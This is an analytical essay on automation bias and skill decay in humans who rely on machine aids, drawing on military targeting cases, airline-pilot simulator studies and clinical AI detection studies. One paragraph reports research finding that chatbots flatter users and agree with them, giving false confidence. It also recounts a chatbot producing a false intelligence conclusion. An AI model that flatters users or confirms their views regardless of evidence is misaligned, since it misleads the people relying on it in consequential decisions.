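In operations, people work under real pressure and their mistakes can kill, but investigators seldom know what the same people would have decided without the machine. In a well-known early case, the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, was involved in two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. According to Horowitz and Kahn, the causes included failures in automated tracking and in the system that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They describe a cascade of human and machine failures in which an automated aid made an error and established practice favoured the automated settings.

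The crews may have trusted the system too much, but this does not show that they had become worse at identifying aircraft. Only a test without the automated identification could show that. If their unit expected them to leave the system on its automated settings, they were doing their job as their superiors had defined it.

The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, southern Iran, is harder to interpret because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. On 28 February, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* summarises a Bloomberg report on the inquiry, which puts the number of children killed at 123. A UN-backed mission counted more than 150 dead and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime.

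The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* gives Bloomberg's account of why the error was not corrected. Satellite pictures had shown changes to the site for almost a decade, and by the time of the attack it had separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. An analyst noticed some of the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, also identifies the analyst's missed note and the unconnected systems as the central failures.

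It is unclear whether Maven nominated the school. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites Bloomberg for the claim that Maven recommended the site, but The New Indian Express says the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack it. Military Times reported that officials had not said whether a person verified the target. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) quoted former military officials and others familiar with the campaign who blamed people.

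The officials who told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven also said these staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If the officials are right, staff took the absence of a warning to mean the intelligence was sound. Researchers call this an error of omission. The aircraft experiments could not measure it because participants never had to notice anything the algorithm had not flagged.

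Even this account of Minab does not show that anyone had lost a skill. The analyst in 2019 evidently could see that the site had changed. A skilled officer who received only old pictures and a record listing the site as a base would have had little chance of recognising it as a school. The officials also told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming opening assault had left less time to finalise targets, and that the military had cut its civilian-protection staff. Hovd's account, in which the organisation stops using knowledge that individuals have, fits these facts better than Vallor's.

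In September 2026, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) described an intelligence report that circulated in the spring, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* relates what four sources told CNN. An analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo, and it produced a false conclusion from classified and public material. The analyst missed the error and used AI again to format the report. Boarding teams were ready and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely and stopped the operation.

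This was a decision to board a ship, not to kill, although an armed boarding could have led to deaths. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used, according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* adds that nobody has disclosed what checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation.

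The analyst seems to have deferred to the chatbot, but the commanders apparently trusted a colleague's work. The report looked like any other, and they did not know that a chatbot had supplied its conclusion. Training them to be wary of machines would not have helped unless someone had told them that a machine was involved. There is also no evidence of lost skill. Nobody has reported how well this analyst assessed cargo before chatbots existed, and the officials who looked closely did find the error. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military had no common guidelines for catching them.

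### When people defer

People in the experiments deferred most when they had little to check the machine against. They could see the stranger's hands in Dobos's clips and the wings and tail in the easier aircraft rounds, but in Holbrook's task the symbol had vanished. Hallam can look for children's clothes in the footage of a house, but if the software connects the house's owner to a militant group through thousands of phone records, she has hardly more to go on than Holbrook's participants did. She would probably defer most when the identification depends on data that only software can process.

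A machine's good record may also make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If Hallam's software is wrong once in 200 recommendations, she will see an error every five shifts on average, and on most days careful checking will find nothing. In Holbrook's study and the aircraft task, by contrast, the machine's advice was wrong about half the time. Participants had more reason to be suspicious than Hallam has, but nobody gave them the feedback that might have made them suspicious.

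This makes the outcome calculations for machine assistance less favourable. Those calculations assume that the rate at which officers catch mistakes falls only because they lose skill. If people also relax as the software improves, an army could replace a mediocre system with a better one and its officers could catch a smaller share of the remaining errors without any of them losing skill. Total errors might still fall, but by less than one would expect from the improvement in the software.

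People may defer more on facts than on moral questions. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, compared people advised by a robot with people advised by a human. Those with the robot often doubted its moral authority, and none mentioned following it blindly. One called it "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice." Participants were explaining their own decisions, so they may have underestimated the robot's influence. Even if their accounts are accurate, an officer who makes the moral decision herself can still be badly misled if she accepts the software's facts. For example, if she believes that a house contains one militant and no civilians, she has little reason to question whether attacking it is right.

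Language models may also encourage deference by agreeing with the user. Defense One (2026), describing work by Princeton researchers, says that chatbots that flatter their users give them false confidence and isolate them within their existing biases. In Holbrook's experiments, participants who kept their answer after the robot agreed became about 16 points more confident, even though the robot agreed at random. An officer who asks a chatbot to check her assessment might therefore become more confident because it agreed, even if its agreement was no evidence that she was right, and still feel that she had reached the decision herself. Defense One also reports that Wharton researchers found people spending less and less time scrutinising the output of language models. Neither group studied lethal decisions.

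Orders and procedures can produce the same approvals as deference. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, senior leaders are at fault, not a biased operator. On Lavender, they say only that early reports that officers had seconds to decide were likely incorrect, and that the army's use of the system reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted. An officer who approves a target because it meets her commander's threshold may have no opinion about the software. She still gets little practice in judging, so Vallor's argument would apply equally to her and to someone who trusts the machine too much.

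None of the experiments lasted long enough to show whether people defer more as they repeat the task. Researchers could investigate this in a working cell by occasionally asking officers for a verdict before the recommendation appears. If over a year the officers' final decisions moved closer to the software's, but their first verdicts stayed as accurate as before, they would be deferring more without having lost skill. If their first verdicts became less accurate, that would be evidence of skill decay. The researchers would have to ask only occasionally, because giving a first verdict on every target would keep officers in practice and could prevent the decay the study was looking for.

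## What automated cockpits show about skill loss

Nobody has followed officers in a targeting cell long enough to see whether their unaided judgment gets worse. Much of the best evidence on this kind of skill loss comes from airline pilots, who supervise automated systems for most of each flight and occasionally have to fly without them.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the problem. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants and took some examples from the flight deck. She observed that engineers who think operators are unreliable try to design them out of the system, then leave them the tasks that the engineers could not work out how to automate. The operators watch the machine and take over only when it fails. At that point they need more skill than usual, but automation has deprived them of practice.

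According to Bainbridge, an experienced operator changes a setting with few adjustments and the process moves smoothly to its new level, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. After a long time only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. She also can't easily tell whether the readings are swinging because the plant is faulty or because she has misjudged her corrections.

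Bainbridge expected knowledge to fade too, because people recall best what they use often. In 1983 former manual operators still monitored many automated plants, and she reported a concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. Vallor's supervisor argument applies similar reasoning to the use of armed force.

A lack of preparation can look like a lack of skill. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly doesn't have that feel, however skilled she is. If a tester gave Major Hallam raw footage and demanded a decision within a minute, a poor answer might show only that she lacked time to take in the case.

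### How skills fade without use

Bainbridge offered an argument and a handful of supporting studies but did not measure how much skill people lose. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles on people who had trained in a task and then stopped doing it. Immediately after training, performance had hardly changed (d = −0.01). After more than a year without practice, it had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, the average person tested after such a gap would do worse than about 92 percent of people who had just finished training. People lost more skill on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks that demanded accuracy than on tasks that demanded speed.

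The figure for gaps of over a year is probably the least reliable. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger review of skills with a physical component, drew 1,344 results from 457 reports. It describes earlier reviews as relying on a modest number of studies, most of which tested people after short gaps. Armies particularly need evidence on long gaps because, as MITRE's *The Doing* (2021) points out, a soldier may go through a whole career without performing some tasks for real and must still be ready to do them.

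In *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) link the difference between physical and cognitive tasks to how much thought a skill requires once learned. With practice, some skills come to need very little thought, as when an adult knows that two and two make four without counting. Complex judgments require attention and memory every time, and these skills decline more with disuse.

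Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer found the same difference between manual and cognitive skills in a 1971 experiment on instrument flying. They trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they were significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of the remaining steps and picturing where the aircraft was. American rules take this difference into account by letting a pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years fly without passengers under visual rules, but barring her from flying on instruments after six months.

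Those pilots had stopped flying altogether, whereas Hallam still judges targets every day with software doing part of the work. Macnamara and colleagues think this partial disuse is harder to notice. Someone who has not flown for a year knows it, but a radiologist whose software helps to find tumours still gets good results, so nothing warns her that she might do badly alone. In the same paper, they predict that AI assistants will cause more skill decay than an autopilot does, because the assistants take over more of the thinking. They offer a theoretical argument without new data, and in 2024 they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skill.

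They also report that practice accounts for 0 to 20 percent of the variation in performance, depending on the field. This figure describes differences between people, who start from different levels and learn at different rates. It doesn't measure how much ability a person loses when she stops practising.

### Sixteen pilots without their automation

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The seven captains and nine first officers, all volunteers, averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, 73 percent of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and tracks the aircraft along it. Each pilot flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the crew abandons the landing and climbs away. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on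 request but gave no advice.

The pilots first flew by hand without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows how to steer. Only two of the 16 said they practised this way. During the arrival, they left the assigned course in one of 48 cases, missed the assigned speed by more than 10 knots in seven, and the assigned altitude by more than 300 feet in five. With the automation on, the numbers were zero, four and one. Casner and colleagues concluded that these skills were rusty but largely intact. The pilots did worse in the more hurried missed approach, where they were off the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases in one of the two hand-flying conditions.

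The 16 pilots had much more trouble when they had to navigate by radio beacon without the flight management computer. All of them had trained in this early in their careers, but none still practised it.

| Task without the flight management computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
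| Identify the point for abandoning the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning the approach | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error. Nearly all of the pilots still knew how to work the equipment. They made mistakes because they did not keep checking the chart, working out where they were and deciding what had to happen next. On a normal flight, the computer does most of this for them.

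Casner and colleagues also disabled the system that warns of instrument faults, then introduced three faults. In 47 of 48 cases, the pilot remarked that something was wrong, but many then failed to investigate. When one altimeter lagged, five pilots did not check the others, and all five strayed from their altitude. The main difficulty was therefore not recognising the faults, although Macnamara and colleagues describe the result as a failure to recognise and handle them. The equivalent for Hallam would be noticing something odd in the file on a house and not asking for older photographs.

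The hardest fault was a blockage that made every airspeed reading wrong. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, meaning the wings were close to losing lift. Half the pilots set it off at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

About every two minutes during the rest of the session, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time while the flight management computer was navigating, compared with 5 percent without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills only if they follow the computer's work. If so, an officer who works through each recommendation might keep a skill that a colleague using the same software loses. But with only 16 pilots, the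 true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Inattentive pilots might also have been worse navigators from the start.

The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers tested the pilots once and had no earlier scores to compare. They also had no group of pilots who had spent their careers flying without automation. Every pilot remembered considerable training in beacon navigation, so they had probably once been better at it. Decay is a less certain explanation for the poor handling of instrument faults, because some pilots may never have learned to diagnose an unfamiliar one. Three of the 16 did not recall much early training in handling faults, and pilots who said their airline sometimes practised this did no better than the rest.

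### Recent practice and long experience

If skill decays through disuse, recent practice should matter more than experience from long ago. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, gave 66 airline pilots a demanding manual flying task, and an examiner judged a significant proportion of them poor. Their performance depended more on how much they had recently flown by hand than on their long-term manual experience. The same was true of their control of airspeed, and investigators have cited poor airspeed control as a cause of many accidents involving manual flying. In a 2010 paper, Ebbatson and three colleagues also linked very recent flying to the way pilots moved the controls.

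Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, compared short-haul and long-haul crews at a European airline. The airline's roster department chose 126 pilots at random, which avoided the risk that only confident pilots would volunteer. Each pilot hand-flew a ten-minute simulated approach to Munich in gusty wind and low cloud, after the autopilot and flight director had failed.

| Group | Pilots | Average age | Years since flight school | Landings in past 30 days |
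|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 5.8 | 16.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 12.2 | 2.4 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 18.1 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 24.4 | 3.5 |

The long-haul pilots flew less accurately, and whether a pilot flew short-haul or long-haul predicted accuracy better than anything else. Comparing the four groups helps to separate the effect of recent practice from that of age. Short-haul captains were older than long-haul first officers and had left flight school six years earlier, but had made about seven times as many recent landings. If age or time since training were the main cause of the difference, the long-haul first officers should have flown more accurately.

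Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, analysed the same approaches in more detail. They measured deviation from the ideal path in dots, the marks on the cockpit display. Between 1,000 and 270 feet, while the pilots were still in cloud, the published averages work out at about 0.29 dots for long-haul pilots and 0.15 for short-haul pilots. The typical long-haul pilot was about twice as far off the path as the typical short-haul pilot, but still within the licensing limit of one dot.

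In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers, many of whom were probably also in the larger group. Seven of the captains and two of the first officers exceeded the limits. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, with the captains doing worse, about one time in 20. The difference between the groups' average deviations was much clearer.

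Neither comparison isolates the effect of practice. The long-haul pilots flew the Airbus A340, which is more than four times as heavy as the short-haul A320 and lands faster. The researchers expected pilots to fly the two with similar precision because Airbus designed them to handle alike, but they acknowledge that the aircraft may account for some of the difference. In the smaller study, the captains' last two simulator sessions had concentrated more on executive decisions, while the first officers had practised manual flying. A better test would follow the same pilots as they moved between fleets.

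Haslbeck and Hoermann's results are better evidence that people lose precision without recent practice than that automation erodes flying skills, which is the claim in their subtitle. Both fleets were highly automated. The clearest difference in their pilots' practice was the number of landings, and long-haul pilots would make few landings even in an aircraft without an autopilot.

These results seem to conflict with Casner's finding that manual control was largely intact. This may be because Casner and colleagues counted only deviations large enough to matter in operation, whereas the German researchers measured much smaller ones. A pilot can lose precision long before she becomes unable to control the aircraft, and Bainbridge had predicted that fine timing and adjustment would suffer most.

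She may also not know that she has lost the skill, as Macnamara and colleagues fear. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres without automation, and they performed below the standard for an airline licence. According to Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, the pilots had rated their own skill higher than their flying justified. But many people overrate themselves at tasks they have never been good at. To show that the pilots had failed to notice a decline, Gillen would have needed ratings and test scores from earlier in their careers.

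### Lost skill and confusion in accidents

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot had disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the Airbus A330 stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never identified the stall. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

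Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues cite this crash as a prominent sign of poor manual flying skill. The final report by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, gives a more complicated explanation. Using the flight recorders, the investigators identified several separate failures. The crew's inappropriate control inputs were a failure of handling. The crew also failed to understand the situation, because they did not connect the loss of airspeed with the procedure for it and did not diagnose the stall. Monitoring failed too, as the second pilot was late to notice the climb and did too little to correct it. The investigators thought that the flight director's commands might have led the crew to believe they were doing the right thing.

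They also found that the pilots had no training at high altitude in flying by hand or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. To that extent, the accident involved skills the pilots had never acquired rather than skills they had lost. Casner's experiment suggests that they may not have been unusually weak pilots, since almost all of his pilots set off the stall warning when their airspeed readings failed.

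Manual flying played a larger part in an earlier accident described by Ebbatson. The crew of an Airbus A321 returning to East Midlands airport in good weather chose to fly the approach by hand. They forgot to select the approach mode, so the flight director did not prompt them to descend. When they realised this, they switched the flight director off and continued on the basic instruments. The aircraft was only slightly high and had enough distance to recover, but the pilot could not steady it, let the speed fall too far, and struck the tail on the runway.

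Because the crew could have recovered from the original mistake, the investigators could identify inadequate manual skill as a significant factor in its own right. They could not tell from the approach alone whether the pilot had once flown better, and an inquiry into a bad strike would face the same problem.

### What regulators have done

In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to promote manual flying when conditions were suitable. A rule later that year required airlines to train pilots in simulators for full stalls, hand-flown slow flight and the loss of reliable airspeed by March 2019. The crew of Air France 447 had needed similar skills.

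An FAA advisory circular of November 2022 covers manual flying, monitoring and the management of automated systems. Airlines do not have to follow it, but the simulator training is compulsory. Macnamara and colleagues report that, after a rise in near misses and other signs of declining skill, the FAA recommended that pilots periodically use their manual skills on the majority of flights. In 2025, the FAA's safety site included the *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills Report* by IATA, the airlines' trade association, among the material for an event.

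Flying by hand more often does not necessarily preserve the skills that Casner's pilots had most trouble with. A pilot can steer manually while the flight management computer tracks her position and the flight director shows her where to point the nose. Eleven of the 16 pilots said they practised at least sometimes with the autopilot off and the flight director on. Casner and colleagues doubt that this keeps even instrument scanning sharp. They recommend separate practice or closer monitoring of the computer for navigation and diagnosis, though they are unsure how much people can improve at watching a system that seldom fails. An army setting practice requirements for officers would likewise have to identify which part of the work the software had taken over.

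### From pilots to approving officers

The pilots in these studies had learned to fly by hand before they relied on automation. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold if future pilots receive less of this training. The studies are therefore relevant to Hallam, who spent eight years judging raw files, but provide little evidence about Lieutenant Marsh, who has always had recommendations in front of her. We should not expect Marsh to keep even the skills that Casner's pilots retained, because those pilots had once practised them thoroughly.

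Airlines also test their pilots regularly. The pilots in the smaller German study had four simulator sessions a year, and a quarter of the captains still went outside the licensing limits. A pilot flying by hand also sees a needle move within seconds when she drifts off course. Hallam may never learn whether she was right to refuse a target, and nobody has to test her without the software. So if judging targets depends on practice as navigation does, she could lose skill for longer before anyone noticed. Tests in flight simulators cannot show whether moral judgment decays in this way.

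Pilots' loss of skill has not made flying more dangerous overall. Macnamara and colleagues credit autopilots with improving safety, partly by sparing crews hours of continuous attention. Flying became much safer over the decades in which automation spread, although better engines, collision warnings and training also contributed. This is consistent with good software preventing more mistakes than its users' lost skill adds. But the benefit in aviation depends on automation that rarely fails and usually makes its failures obvious. For example, an alarm sounds when the autopilot disconnects, but none sounds when a targeting recommendation is wrong.

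## What clinical decision support shows about skill loss

Doctors who use diagnostic software are in a position much closer to Major Hallam's than pilots who use an autopilot are, because an autopilot flies the aircraft itself. Targeting software gives Major Hallam a finding about a person, which she accepts or rejects. Diagnostic software marks what may be disease in an image, and the doctor decides whether to believe it. Clinics also keep records of what doctors found before the software arrived, so researchers can compare doctors' unaided performance before and after its introduction.

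The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Detection software draws a box around anything that resembles one. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma. A higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention. Spotting an adenoma is a perceptual task, closer to noticing children's clothes on a washing line than to judging how many deaths a strike could justify.

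### The fall in four Polish clinics

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced detection software at the end of 2021. After that, a random schedule set which days the software was on. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before its introduction with examinations from the next three months on days when the software was off. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, while the doctors were getting used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

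Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). After it arrived, on days when they worked without it, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4 percent). The difference is 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000 examined.

The doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after, so these are not 60 missed cancers. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, averaged 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after, but they were so rare that the study could easily have missed a change in how often doctors found them.

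The fall also varied a great deal between centres. The rates for the later period at each centre follow from the published counts.

| Centre | Before the software | After, software off | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |
| All | 28.4% | 22.4% | −6.0 |

Without Centre 3, the rate falls from 24.7 to 20.2 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the large falls at Centres 1 and 3 could reflect regression to the mean, in which a centre that does unusually well in one period, partly by luck, tends to do less well in the next. This could explain why the best centres fell most, but it would explain the fall in the average only if the four centres together had an unusually good autumn.

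### Other explanations for the fall

The random schedule determined only whether the software was on or off each day once it had been introduced. The claim about lost skill depends on comparing the periods before and after the introduction, so anything else that changed between them could have caused the fall.

The mix of patients in the study changed after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The people who had been waiting may have had less urgent symptoms and fewer adenomas. This is hard to check because the researchers did not know why doctors had referred 37 percent of the patients.

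Budzyń and colleagues point out that the later patients included more men and more people under sedation, both of which should have raised the detection rate. But they were younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and adenomas are much more common in older people. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower than before. The age adjustment was rough because it only separated patients under 60 from the rest.

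Workload might also have played a part. Doctors who did more diagnostic examinations because screening had stopped were not necessarily busier overall, but the study has no data on how long they spent inspecting each bowel, so hurrying remains a possible explanation. The study also covers only one period before the software was introduced and one after, so nobody can separate the effect of the software from that of the season.

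With the software on, the doctors found an adenoma in 186 of 734 patients, or 25.3 percent, a lower rate than before they had the software. In randomised trials, such software has raised the detection rate by about 8 points on average, so the same doctors with the same patients should have reached about 36 percent. The data fit two explanations for the shortfall. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have begun to inspect the bowel less thoroughly, and the software can only mark what the camera shows.

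Published reactions differed on how much the study shows. Healthcare in Europe (2025) quotes a comment calling the paper "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling". Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that factors other than AI might have influenced the findings. Budzyń and Romańczyk themselves told GI & Hepatology News that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior". They were more cautious in a reply to letters in the journal, written with Yuichi Mori, which describes the study as hypothesis-generating and asks for trials to determine whether the effect is real. The reply also cites Haslbeck and Hoermann's study of airline pilots as a similar case, although both groups of pilots in that study flew highly automated aircraft.

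In one of those letters, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the result but object to calling it harm. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts. For example, doctors might watch each frame less closely but take more care to expose every fold of the bowel. They consider this "skill reallocation" unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the tool is missing or wrong. This is a reasonable account of what good automation could do. But if the Polish doctors had shifted their effort to something more useful, they should have found more adenomas with the software on than they used to find alone, and the figures don't show that.

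### Lost practice or a habit of waiting

If the software did cause the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. The doctors still did 47 percent of their examinations in the later period without the software. It would be surprising if people with decades of experience lost a skill in three months while still practicing it that often.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that people who get used to prompts become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without them. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors moved their eyes less while the software was on. In another letter, the gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov take this to mean that doctors wait for the software's marks instead of searching the bowel themselves.

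This fits Ringquist and Thompson's worry that deference is a habit, which Hallam could carry into her Fridays with raw files. The Polish doctors also had regular days without the software, and those days may not have protected them. A habit of waiting for prompts might disappear after a few weeks away from the software, whereas a lost skill would be less likely to return that easily. An army that tested Hallam only once, the day after a week of approvals, could mistake the habit for lost skill.

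The same habit would distort trials of the software. An evaluator who compared the Polish doctors' results on days with and without the software would conclude that it raised detection from 22.4 to 25.3 percent, and would miss that the doctors had reached 28.4 percent before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why randomised trials have found such large benefits. An army could make the same mistake if it compared officers with and without recommendations after months of daily use.

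### Studies in Norway and Japan that found no decline

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested how doctors perform after losing the software. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) that she judged to be 5 millimetres or larger, rather than counting adenomas, which a laboratory has to confirm.

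| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software than before it. The less experienced doctors' apparent gain, from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, almost disappears when the analysis accounts for which doctor did each examination. For both groups, the margin of error allows a fall of about five percentage points, not much smaller than the fall in the Polish study. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

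The experienced doctors did no better with the software than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that these doctors may have been less enthusiastic about it, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. If the experienced doctors mostly ignored the software, they had little opportunity to become dependent on it, and we can infer little from their results about an officer who follows most of the machine's recommendations.

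Pedersen and colleagues think the timing of the tests may explain why their result differs from the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A temporary loss of vigilance would show up in the Polish doctors' results and could have disappeared before the Norwegian doctors were tested.

But a Japanese study with the same kind of continuing exposure also found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one hospital for three years after it put the detection software in half of its examination rooms. The study compared 2,356 patients examined with the software and 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Fifty-three doctors carried out these examinations, according to an *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). In the rooms without the software,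 doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25 percent improved over time, and those who started below that rate showed no significant change.

The Japanese result is not conclusive. An approving editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the study covered a single hospital and that the team included developers of the software. (The editorial also wrongly says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors. That study had none.) Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to the software. That improvement could hide some harm from the software.

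A critical letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out a more troubling pattern in the Japanese data. Doctors found significantly more large adenomas and invasive cancers in the rooms without the software, and the rate of invasive cancer there was more than double. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. This is possible, but invasive cancers are usually easier to see than tiny polyps, and because the hospital did not randomise its patients, more of the seriously ill may have gone to the rooms without the software. But if the letter is right, a doctor's adenoma detection rate could hold steady while she became worse at finding the most dangerous growths.

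### Mistakes made with the aid switched on

Another group of medical experiments has produced much more dramatic figures, but they measure automation bias. The best known is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) and is described in detail in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez's (2026) review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

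Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the system's suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3 and 24.8 percent for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3 and 45.5 percent for the most experienced. Long experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

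None of this shows skill decay. The radiologists made their mistakes when shown wrong suggestions, in an experiment too short for a skill to fade. The figures compare how they did with right and wrong suggestions, so we can't use them to judge how well the radiologists would have done alone, or whether they had once done better. The share of wrong suggestions was also far higher than a hospital would tolerate.

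Another experiment in Sánchez's review did measure unaided performance. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI failed to mark, the median reader caught 71 percent without the prompts but only 39 percent with them. The readers still had the skill but did not use it when the AI had not marked a cancer. Some Central Command staff reportedly made the same kind of error of omission with Maven.

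Doctors may not defer to machines more than to people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount. Part of what looks like trust in software may be that people find it hard to disregard any advice when they are unsure.

### Doctors who are still learning

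Lieutenant Marsh has always worked with machine recommendations, so the most relevant clinical evidence would come from doctors who learned with the software from their first day. In *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026) warn that such doctors may never acquire some skills at all. They call this "never-skilling" and consider it a greater long-term threat to medical education than the loss of existing skills. They argue for this but give no data.

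The colonoscopy studies hardly test Marsh's case. The Polish study included only experienced doctors, and the Japanese one left out examinations by novices. The closest available evidence comes from the less experienced doctors in Norway. Before the study began, each had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, so they had already learned the basics without the software. They found more polyps while they had it and lost most or all of that gain when it was taken away. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the gain to last.

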